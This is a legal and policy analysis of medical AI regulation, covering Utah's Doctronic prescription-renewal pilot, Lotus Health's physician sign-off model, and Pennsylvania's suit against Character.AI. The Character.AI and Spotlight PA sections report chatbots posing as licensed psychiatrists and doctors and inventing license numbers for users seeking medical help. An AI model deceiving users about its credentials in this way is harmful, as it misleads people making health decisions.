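Utah's medical licensing board advises the Division of Professional Licensing, but the division did not consult the board before signing. The service went live in December 2025, Deseret News (2026) reported, and the state announced it in January. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. Speaking for himself, he summarized the state's attitude as "no, you don't have a say in it."

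On April 20, 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members wrote to the state asking it to suspend the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose still suits the patient. Patients who keep refilling without such a check can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

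The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the two agencies wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They considered the program safe because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded the members that the board's role is advisory, and added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

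The reply addressed the risk to patients in April but did not really answer the board. The pilot is meant to test whether Utah can stop requiring a doctor's approval. Doctors still approve everything in phase one, but that is little evidence that phase three will be safe.

Public Citizen supported the suspension and argued that an office with expertise in technology should defer to the medical board on medical practice. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose renewals without a doctor's approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe, but it did not ask Utah to stop the pilot. It also wanted clear lines of responsibility before the state reduces physician review at all.

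The state has since given the board a larger role. AI office director Zach Boyd said the office had set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Slides the State of Utah prepared for the board list other changes, including outside checks of Doctronic's data, stronger requirements on health records and the removal of one drug.

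### Missed doses and missing records

The state's first argument for the pilot is that AI renewals can help people who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment. The AI office's May memorandum cites estimates that about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that missed medication is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

The pilot could prevent far fewer than the 125,000 deaths, because people also skip medicine when they forget, dislike the side effects or feel fine. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, including the cost of the drug. On his figures, friction would account for roughly 37,500 deaths, and faster renewals could prevent only some of those. Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic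 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

The state's argument is stronger when it compares the AI with ordinary care. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The medical board described how doctors ought to handle renewals, and many evidently don't do it that way. But a board can discipline a doctor who approves refills carelessly, and Utah has waived that discipline for the doctor whose name is on an AI renewal.

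The memorandum then asked whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record, and considered three options:

- **Option A:** Require either the record or a free video visit with a Doctronic doctor.
- **Option B:** Recommend the record or the visit, let the patient decline both, and write down why.
- **Option C:** Change nothing.

The office chose Option B because it worried that a strict requirement would shut out patients who have no regular doctor and therefore no record to retrieve. But Option A would have let those patients take the free video visit instead. It would have excluded only people who refused both or could not manage a video call.

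The office also argued that records would add little safety, because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine lab tests. But in its own memorandum, the office said recent lab results are useful for metformin and statins, which are both on the list. It also proposed requiring current lab results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. The office wanted flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, taken off the list.

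Those proposals are sensible and show that the medical board's concerns had some effect. They also make Option A look like the better choice. One video visit is a small burden for a patient who may then get renewals for months, and it would give at least one doctor a reason to know who the patient is.

### What the first results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

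Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages would mean:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agrees | about 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, second doctor approves | about 43 |
| Neither doctor approves on the information available | about 22 |
| AI refers the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor considers the referral overly cautious | about 87 |

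In phase three, most of those 22 renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. Many might be harmless. After about three months, Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as posing no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk, and the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

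The 97 percent figure calls for caution because Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing and the sample was small. The second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, and it could not catch errors that both the AI and the first doctor had missed. The American College of Physicians also noted that agreement with a doctor does not by itself prove that a system is safe to work alone. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative.

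Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after doctors called some referrals overly cautious. That would help patients who wait unnecessarily for a doctor, but the AI could also approve some requests that it now correctly refers. The earlier agreement rates would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

About seven months after the January announcement, the pilot was still in phase one. Either the service had reached fewer than 250 patients or the state had kept doctors reviewing beyond that minimum. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. A 10 percent sample would breach the plan unless the AI office amended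 it in writing.

The agreement was due to expire around October 24, 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, with at least 30 days' notice. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), published on October 9, still lists Doctronic among Utah's pilots, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI. The article came out two weeks before the expiry date, so it does not show whether the state granted an extension.

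### Who owes the patient a duty?

Utah suspended public enforcement against the company and the named doctor, but it left the duty of care in place. A patient harmed by a bad renewal can still sue, and Doctronic now accepts that each renewal creates a doctor-patient relationship.

It is much less clear who owes the remaining duty. In its May memorandum, the AI office wrote that it expected Doctronic itself to assume duties of care, because the company takes part in clinical decisions. Doctronic rewrote its terms as the office had asked, but the new terms treat each renewal as the named doctor's practice of medicine, not Doctronic's, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal."

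Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a man who mentioned unusual bruising, and he has a serious bleed. He sues the named doctor, who never saw his answers. He could argue that no competent doctor would let thousands of prescriptions be issued in their name without seeing them, or that the doctor should have tested the AI's rules for blood thinners. The doctor would reply that the state approved this arrangement. If the man sues Doctronic instead, the company can point to its terms, under which the doctor is the one practicing medicine. He could still claim that Doctronic designed or ran its software negligently, but a court or arbitrator may or may not hold software to a doctor's standard. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said that courts have not worked out liability for such cases, mostly because nobody has brought them.

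The agreement leaves the duty unclear, and the terms move much of it to a doctor who may have had no part in the decision. This is the two-company model, but with even less for the doctor to do. A clinician at an ordinary telehealth practice signs the prescription, whereas in phase three the affiliated practice would only put a name on most renewals and check a small sample.

Utah could fix much of this without waiting for a permanent licensing system for AI. It could require Doctronic to answer for every AI renewal as if a doctor it employed had approved it, and to carry a minimum amount of insurance. Doctronic would have little reason to call this unfair, since it told the state that its AI would perform "the prescription renewal function currently performed by physicians." The state has less time to act than it did in May because other companies now use the same kind of agreement. The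 Utah Department of Commerce signed one with Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs, and again waived enforcement over the AI's renewals but left patients' legal remedies in place.

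## Lotus Health: doctors who sign off on AI decisions

Lotus Health, founded in San Francisco, promises that a doctor will approve every AI recommendation, whereas Utah plans to let Doctronic's AI issue most prescription renewals before any doctor sees them. In the Lotus app, an AI gathers a patient's records and discusses the problem with them at any hour. A doctor then approves or changes the recommendation and writes any prescription. The service is free and requires no insurance because Lotus earns its money from sponsorships in the app, according to PYMNTS's *Lotus Health AI Raises $41 Million to Build AI-Powered Model*.

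### Who employs the doctors?

Lotus Health AI, Inc. sells the app through Apple's App Store. An earlier listing had a Lotus Health AI copyright notice, so the same company presumably owns the software. The current listing refers to "our medical team" but doesn't name a medical practice.

Other telehealth companies, including Doctronic, are more explicit than Lotus about who provides the care. PlushCare's *Terms Of Use* state that physician-owned professional corporations (PCs) provide it, and that PlushCare does not provide it directly. Lotus probably relies on a PC too, at least in California, where clinical telehealth requires one, according to Bay Legal's *Telehealth business formation in California*. If so, the doctors and the PC owe the professional duties, while Lotus, which raised $41 million from investors, can say it supplies software. An injured patient might have to sue just to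 learn the PC's name, although the words "our medical team" would help with a claim of apparent agency.

Lotus promises that board-certified physicians review every clinical recommendation. It also tells users that the app provides general information, not diagnosis or treatment, unless a message is explicitly from a licensed physician. Both statements can be true only if the AI's messages never amount to clinical recommendations, which is hard to ensure when it discusses someone's symptoms and lab results. In a testimonial on the same page, a patient named Nancy credits Lotus with finding two diagnoses in her records that nobody had told her about. Under a function-based rule, a regulator would want to know whether a doctor or the AI told her first.

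The sponsors complicate the doctors' duty of loyalty. Saar Gur, a partner at the investment firm CRV, argues in *Lotus Just Raised $41M* (2026), a reposted press release, that health startups lose patients' trust by building for whoever pays most or by pushing costs onto patients, and that Lotus can grow without doing either. Because care is free, Lotus has no incentive to bill for unnecessary visits. But sponsors are paying customers, and Pennic (2026), in *Lotus Health AI Raises $35M to Make Doctor Visits Free*, expects critics to worry about commercial influence. If sponsorship ever affected the AI's recommendations, the approving doctor would be the patient's main protection.

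### From 24 minutes to 2.4

Lotus says it makes doctors "10 times more productive," which presumably means that each doctor handles ten times as many patients. If the working day stays the same, the doctor has a tenth of the time for each patient. Assuming a doctor in a traditional practice sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day, the time per patient would fall from 24 minutes to 2.4.

Lotus attributes the gain partly to removing administrative work, but that can't explain most of it. Even if paperwork took half of the 24 minutes and software eliminated it, the doctor could see only 40 patients. Reaching 200 means removing 90 percent of the doctor's work per patient, which has to include much of the questioning and reasoning.

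Some cases will also need more time. If 20 of the 200 patients take 12 minutes each, they use half the day and leave 80 seconds for each of the other 180.

For comparison, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors with AI help averaged 519 seconds per written case. The doctors had to set out their reasoning, which takes longer than approving a draft.

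| Pace | Minutes per case | Cases in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional practice (assumed) | 24 | 20 |
| Doctors with AI help in the 2024 trial | about 8.7 | about 55 |
| Ten times the traditional practice | 2.4 | 200 |
| Fastest prescribers at Done Global | 0.5 | 960 |

The 2.4-minute figure is derived from Lotus's claim, not from measurements of its doctors' work. One App Store reviewer describes fast, helpful contact with five Lotus physicians, which is much more than signing off on the AI's decisions. Still, a patient who deals with five doctors may have none who knows their medical history except through the AI's summary.

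The pace matters to the company because doctors' time costs money. Assuming a rate of $150 an hour, a 24-minute review costs $60 and a 2.4-minute review costs $6. Patients pay nothing, so sponsors or investors have to cover the cost of every extra minute.

AI can save time without replacing the visit. *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) reports that Tampa General Hospital and the company K Health plan to open such a service in early 2027. AI would collect the patient's history and symptoms before each visit with one of the health system's physicians, who could then ask about anything the AI missed.

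### Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

Doctors are generally more accurate with AI help, but they don't reliably catch its mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer randomly assigned an AI assistant to some of the consultations. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent of those without it.

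The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistake on their own. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they couldn't. The gap suggests that doctors followed bad advice, but it was not statistically significant. The cases were deliberately difficult, and one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 percent longer, so the study does not show that doctors can get the same benefit in a tenth of the time.

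In a larger randomized trial, pathologists read lung samples both with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist went from right to wrong. The AI therefore rarely misled these specialists, and it corrected 477 of their errors. But when the AI was wrong, their review usually didn't catch the error, probably because the same samples were hard for both.

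In one study, doctors were more likely to abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's wrong one if a source seemed to support the AI. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, who answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

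Those numbers are small, and the best-supported errors may have come from the hardest questions. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This made the AI easier to resist than it would be at a service like Lotus, where a doctor who begins with the AI's draft has no answer of their own to defend.

Older experiments found larger effects under harsher conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 46 percent, and the most experienced radiologists did best. The researchers had made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few companies would sell a product with that error rate. Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which doctors did worse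 with biased AI advice even when the system displayed a visual explanation.

None of these experiments had doctors approve 200 cases in a day, and that pace would probably make things worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check, and a doctor with 2.4 minutes per case can check very little. An accurate AI might not solve this, since a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct drafts has less reason to look closely at the next one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) makes the same point and adds that sampling cases can't reliably find rare, severe failures. Utah's plan to check a share of renewals has this problem too.

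### When the AI is better than the reviewer

If the AI is much better at diagnosis than the doctor, a doctor's review may add nothing. The strongest evidence of such a gap comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the AI was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

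If a doctor reviews the AI's answers to 100 of the very hard cases, and the AI does as well as it did in the study, 83 answers will be right and 17 wrong. If the doctor catches 30 percent of the errors, about five patients benefit. But if the doctor also wrongly overrules more than about 6 percent of the correct answers, at least as many patients are worse off. A generalist who, working alone, gets 36 percent of such cases right could easily do that. The 30 percent catch rate is invented, and the AI may do worse outside simulated cases, but a more accurate AI gives the doctor more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

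Trials of doctors working with AI support the same conclusion. In the 2024 trial, doctors with AI scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while the AI alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial in which AI helped doctors, but doctors using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes a wearables executive who sees the potential for "completely autonomous self-driving doctors."

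This is a good argument against assuming that a doctor's signature makes care safer, but it is weaker when applied to Lotus, because Lotus uses a different AI system and its patients may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Reviewers can also help in ways besides giving a second diagnosis, such as by noticing that a patient sounds confused or can't safely wait for a lab test.

Greater accuracy also doesn't settle who is responsible for the errors that remain, just as a surgeon's low complication rate doesn't excuse a careless operation. Suppose that in a large service, doctors working alone would injure 100 patients and AI would injure 40. Switching to AI would spare 60 people, which is an excellent reason to use it. But the other 40 would still need someone to pay for their care, and a regulator would still need someone to discipline if the errors came from carelessness.

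A doctor who approves an AI's decision can be held responsible for it, even if the doctor's review never improves a diagnosis. That makes it tempting for a company to keep doctors mainly as people to sue. If review adds nothing medically, it would be more honest for the company to drop it and take on the doctor's duty of care itself.

### Approval without review

A doctor who approves a treatment takes on the ordinary duty of care, no matter how little they did to produce it. Terms.Law's *Telehealth Online Clinics Subscription Apps Compliance California* (2025) explains that California holds online care to the same standard as in-person care and requires a good-faith examination before a doctor prescribes. The doctor can do the examination by telehealth if that suits the condition. A doctor who signs an AI draft without reading it therefore risks discipline by the medical board as well as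 a malpractice suit.

To win that suit, the patient would have to show that a competent doctor would have reviewed the case more carefully, and that this would have prevented the injury. The first should be fairly easy to show if the doctor never opened the file. The second is harder because the defense could use the research to argue that most specialists would have missed the same error, as happened with many of the lung samples, so the failure to look may not have caused the injury.

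The doctor could also argue that quick approval has become normal. If enough doctors came to approve AI drafts in two minutes, an expert witness could describe that as competent care. A court can reject a common practice as careless, but the patient would have to persuade it to do so.

Doctors already expect to be blamed for decisions they make with AI. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 American physicians about how they would use a hypothetical AI tool that recommends drugs. Many of their concerns were legal, and uncertainty about liability would lead them to avoid relying on the tool's output. The interviews assumed a large hospital, where a doctor can decline to use the tool, but at a company built around AI drafts, declining would probably mean leaving the job.

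High volume concentrates the risk on that doctor. Over 250 working days a year, a doctor who handles 20 cases a day handles 5,000 cases, and one who handles 200 a day handles 50,000. If one case in 10,000 led to a lawsuit, the first doctor would be sued once every two years and the second five times a year. Even if the AI halved the rate of injury, the second doctor would still be sued five times as often as the first. Those suits could exhaust a malpractice policy with a fixed annual limit, while the company would keep earning sponsorship money from all 50,000 cases.

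The company that sets the pace may owe the patient less than the doctor does, because it holds no license and, in the usual structure, doesn't employ the doctor. A patient could sue it for ordinary negligence for designing a queue that nobody could review properly, or try vicarious liability or the other doctrines that plaintiffs have used against telehealth companies. A quota would be useful evidence, especially in California, where the 2023 radiology ruling counted a company's control over doctors' workload against it. But a company can avoid a written quota by paying doctors per approval, which gives them a reason to hurry.

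### Is there a limit on cases per doctor?

No general federal or state rule appears to cap how many patients a doctor may treat, or how many AI recommendations a doctor may approve, in a day. Oregon's SB 951 comes closest. It bars management companies from having the final say over how long a clinician may spend with a patient. This protects doctors who want to slow down, but doesn't prevent one from willingly approving 200 cases in a day.

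Federal rules do cap similar laboratory work. A person who screens Pap smears by eye may examine at most 100 slides in an eight-hour day, or one every 4.8 minutes, because tired screeners miss cancers. A doctor working at ten times the assumed traditional pace would have half that time for each patient.

A single cap would work poorly in primary care because renewing an allergy pill takes less thought than assessing chest pain. A state could instead require companies to insert known errors into the queue, stop them before they reach patients, and report how many the doctors caught. If a company's doctors missed too many, the state could require the company to slow its queue or take on the duty of care itself.

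## Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI: unlicensed practice by a chatbot

Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters, has no affiliated medical practice, unlike Lotus, where a doctor signs the AI's recommendations. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, because one of the characters had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, this appears to be the first time a state medical board has sued over an AI chatbot under a medical practice act.

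### The conversation with "Emilie"

Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters. A user writes a character's description, and the company's language model produces what the character says.

Since February 2026, a task force of 12 employees in Pennsylvania's Department of State has looked for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The state had received 18 complaints by May but would not say what led it to Character.AI, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026).

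The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, created a character to chat through, and searched for "psychiatry." He picked Emilie from the many results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could do the assessment, to see if medication might help, the chatbot replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

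Emilie also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and held a British registration. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too and gave a license number that the board says is not valid.

By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The character was evidently popular, but the figure does not show how many users wanted medical help or believed Emilie could provide it.

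Some accounts of the conversation go further than the petition. In a Commonwealth of Pennsylvania release, Governor Josh Shapiro said the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice" within minutes and called the information "really dangerous." Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), a law firm summary, says Emilie claimed authority to prescribe medication. In the petition, Emilie claims only that it can assess whether medication could help. The board does not allege that the remark about depression was wrong or that anyone was hurt.

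Under section 422.38 of Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. The board seeks no damages, only an order that Character Technologies "cease and desist" from the unlawful practice of medicine. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says the state also wants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but the petition's request does not mention one.

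The board requests a very general order. Character Technologies could quickly delete Emilie, but it would have to guess whether it must also remove every other fictional doctor or only stop its model from claiming to be licensed.

### Claiming to be a doctor, or working as one

The petition relies on section 422.10 of the act, which lists four things that only a medical doctor may do. Like California's law, the section includes both title-based and function-based rules.

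| What section 422.10 reserves for doctors | Evidence from the conversation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Practicing medicine | Emilie mentioned depression after hearing symptoms | Weak |
| Purporting to practice medicine | Emilie offered an assessment and claimed seven years of practice | Fairly strong |
| Using a medical title to claim authority to practice | The description read "Doctor of psychiatry" | Strong, if the company answers for the description |
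| Claiming in some other way to be authorized | Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania license and gave a false number | Strongest |

The facts support the title-based theory much better than the function-based one. A friend who heard the same symptoms might have mentioned depression, and the investigator stopped before Emilie assessed him or suggested a treatment. The board's best argument on function is that section 422.38 also forbids an "attempt to offer to practice" medicine. An offer to assess a patient for medication arguably fits those words even if no assessment follows.

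The Petrie-Flom Center essay, by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and I. Glenn Cohen, argues that the case therefore avoids the harder problem of when a conversation becomes medical practice. In mental health, the treatment is often itself a conversation. The usual signs of treatment, such as an appointment, a fee for the visit or a clinic, are also missing when someone discusses homework and despair in the same chat.

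A win for the board would not automatically make Character.AI owe its users a doctor's duty of care, but it might give them an argument for one. In 1926, New York's highest court held a chiropractor who had treated a patient without a medical license to the standards of qualified practitioners, although it ruled that the missing license did not itself prove negligence. An injured user could ask a court to apply the same standards to a company whose chatbot posed as a psychiatrist, but would still have to prove malpractice in the usual way.

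### Would "it's fiction" work as a defense?

Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-playing, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, one of the company's arguments is that a user who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

That argument would be more useful against a user who sued for fraud than against the board, which doesn't need to show that a user was injured or reasonably believed Emilie. But fiction could still matter to whether anyone claimed to be a doctor. Medical boards don't object when an actor on television claims to be a surgeon. The company can say that both sides were playing a part, because "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction and the investigator had created a character of his own.

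The license number is harder to explain as fiction. The investigator asked a factual question that a worried user might also ask, and the answer was false. Viewers don't describe their symptoms to a television surgeon and then ask whether the surgeon can practice in their state. The company could reply that the model treated the question as part of the scene, and it may well have. But if the character answers every question in role, a user has no obvious way to leave the story and check whether the doctor is real.

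A disclaimer helps only if users believe it over what the character tells them. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told the news outlet Spotlight PA that she isn't convinced the warnings get through. In May 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill that, Dechert reports, would not let chatbot operators escape liability under it by telling users they are talking to software. The state could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state Assembly had not then acted on the bill.

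### Who wrote the false license number?

A user created Emilie, but the board sued only the company (Athni 2026, *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*). Suing the company also meant the board did not have to argue that software is itself a "person" who can practice a profession, a central dispute in an insurer's suit against OpenAI.

The company could invoke Section 230, the federal law that bars courts from holding an online service liable as the speaker of information that somebody else provided. The law does not protect a service that is even partly responsible for creating the information. In 2008, for example, a federal appeals court refused to protect a roommate-matching site from housing discrimination claims over questions that the site had written and required users to answer.

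Section 230 may well protect Character Technologies from liability for Emilie's description, "Doctor of psychiatry," because the user who created the character presumably wrote it. The defense is weaker for the license number, which the company's model probably invented during the chat. Kindroid, a rival whose chatbot did the same thing, told Spotlight PA that its model makes up a plausible number to match the role. The defense would be much stronger if the creator had written Emilie's license number into the character's instructions, but the petition does not say what the creator wrote beyond the description.

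Character Technologies could argue that its model is a neutral tool that carries out a user's idea. That argument seems weak because the model composes whole sentences its users never wrote. The company did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a federal court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit.

Free speech is a more serious defense, at least against a broad order. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so the Constitution can protect a false statement. But the justices distinguished that law from bans on fraud and on impersonating officials, which prevent more specific harms. In 2018 the Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but it allowed states to regulate professional conduct that involves speech.

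An order that stopped the model from claiming to hold a real state's medical license would probably survive a legal challenge, since it would prevent a specific deception and leave nearly every story intact. An order against all fictional doctors would be much harder to defend, so the board would improve its chances by asking for the narrower one.

### Spotlight PA's test of ten chatbots

Chatbots on other apps also pose as doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes Spotlight PA's test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, found through online articles and message boards. On each service, a reporter chose an existing doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. The reporter then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

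Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when the reporter asked for one. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

Some of the five results are more worrying than others. On Talkie, the reporter used an existing character, "Dr. Jenna," with more than 37,000 "connectors." The character suggested depression as a possible cause of the symptoms, claimed five years of practice and gave the license number "12345." Replika's chatbot said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who has just typed that instruction is unlikely to be fooled by the answer.

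The test shows that these chatbots can produce false credentials on request, but not how often they do so for ordinary users. Spotlight PA did not choose the ten at random, so the result does not mean that half of all such services would fail. White also does not say how many times the reporter tried each one, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day.

Replika told Spotlight PA that it had "taken measures" in response to concerns raised by the Character.AI suit. The restraint of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggests that the problem can be fixed. A role-playing service would lose some realism, since its characters are supposed to stay in role, but a fictional psychiatrist can be convincing without giving a Pennsylvania license number.

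### Dropping the title and keeping the advice

Several states have written title-based rules for AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's restrictions on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Athni explains that the law bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN after a name and forbids interfaces that falsely imply the user is dealing with a licensed clinician. California's licensing boards enforce the law, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

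AB 489 would make a case like Emilie's easier. Because the law names developers and deployers directly, a California board would not have to persuade a judge that a software company had practiced medicine without a license, and it could prove much of its case with a screenshot.

But a company can comply with AB 489 by changing very little. Suppose Character Technologies relabels Emilie "a good listener," adds a clear notice that it is AI, and blocks any mention of degrees, licenses or years of practice. A user then describes the same symptoms the investigator did. The model replies that they fit major depression, that sertraline often helps and that adults commonly start at 50 milligrams a day. The answer includes no claim to a license, so AB 489 probably doesn't apply, even though the user has received far more medical advice than the investigator did.

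A regulator could argue that such confident advice *implies* a license. The notice would be a good answer to that argument. If the argument succeeded anyway, it would turn a rule based on titles into one based on function without the legislature saying so.

Other states' title-based rules are narrower. Oregon's HB 2748 bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a professional nursing title, according to the legal blog Health Law Advisor. Tennessee's SB 1580, as Athni describes it, prohibits AI systems from representing themselves as licensed mental health professionals. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, but the law Athni describes still permits a chatbot that offers comfort and coping exercises without claiming to be a licensed professional.

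These laws are still worth having. A user who knows that no doctor is involved has more reason to get a second opinion, and a false license number serves no purpose that justifies the risk. But Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen expect companies to remove explicit claims to be licensed, now that a medical board has shown it will sue. If they are right, there will soon be few obvious violations of title-based rules left to punish, even though chatbots will still be giving medical advice.

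Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a case that a rule based on professional titles might not cover, because the reported allegation concerns the advice rather than a false credential. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

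### Product liability and the Garcia case

Someone injured by a chatbot can also sue its maker under product liability law, which makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defective design or an inadequate warning. Such a claim doesn't require a professional license or relationship, so a company can't avoid it by employing no doctors.

Megan Garcia took this route in October 2024, when she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. She alleged, among other things, that the app was defective and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

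The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the characters' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. She held that Garcia could bring product claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

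Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, but it gave later plaintiffs a useful precedent. That same month, Kentucky's attorney general made a similar allegation of defective design in a consumer protection suit over the app's dangers to children.

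Conway's distinction between design and ideas matters for medical advice. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court reasoned that product liability law covers the physical book but not the information in it. A plaintiff who blames an app for keeping a lonely teenager talking for hours, or for having no way to respond to suicidal messages, can point to its design. But a claim over a wrong answer about a drug dose looks more like the mushroom case, because it concerns the information itself.

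That plaintiff could reply that an encyclopedia doesn't question its readers and tailor the answer to them. The plaintiff could also blame the design, since the company chose to let its model discuss doses without checking what other medicines the user takes. In many states, showing that a safer design was feasible would help, and a competitor's more cautious chatbot would be good evidence.

Product liability also sets a different standard from malpractice. A psychiatrist who learns that a patient is suicidal has to assess the danger and respond as a competent psychiatrist would. A chatbot company might satisfy a jury with a prominent warning and a link to a crisis line. Those measures could save lives, but a patient can demand much more from a professional.

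### A new owner for the app

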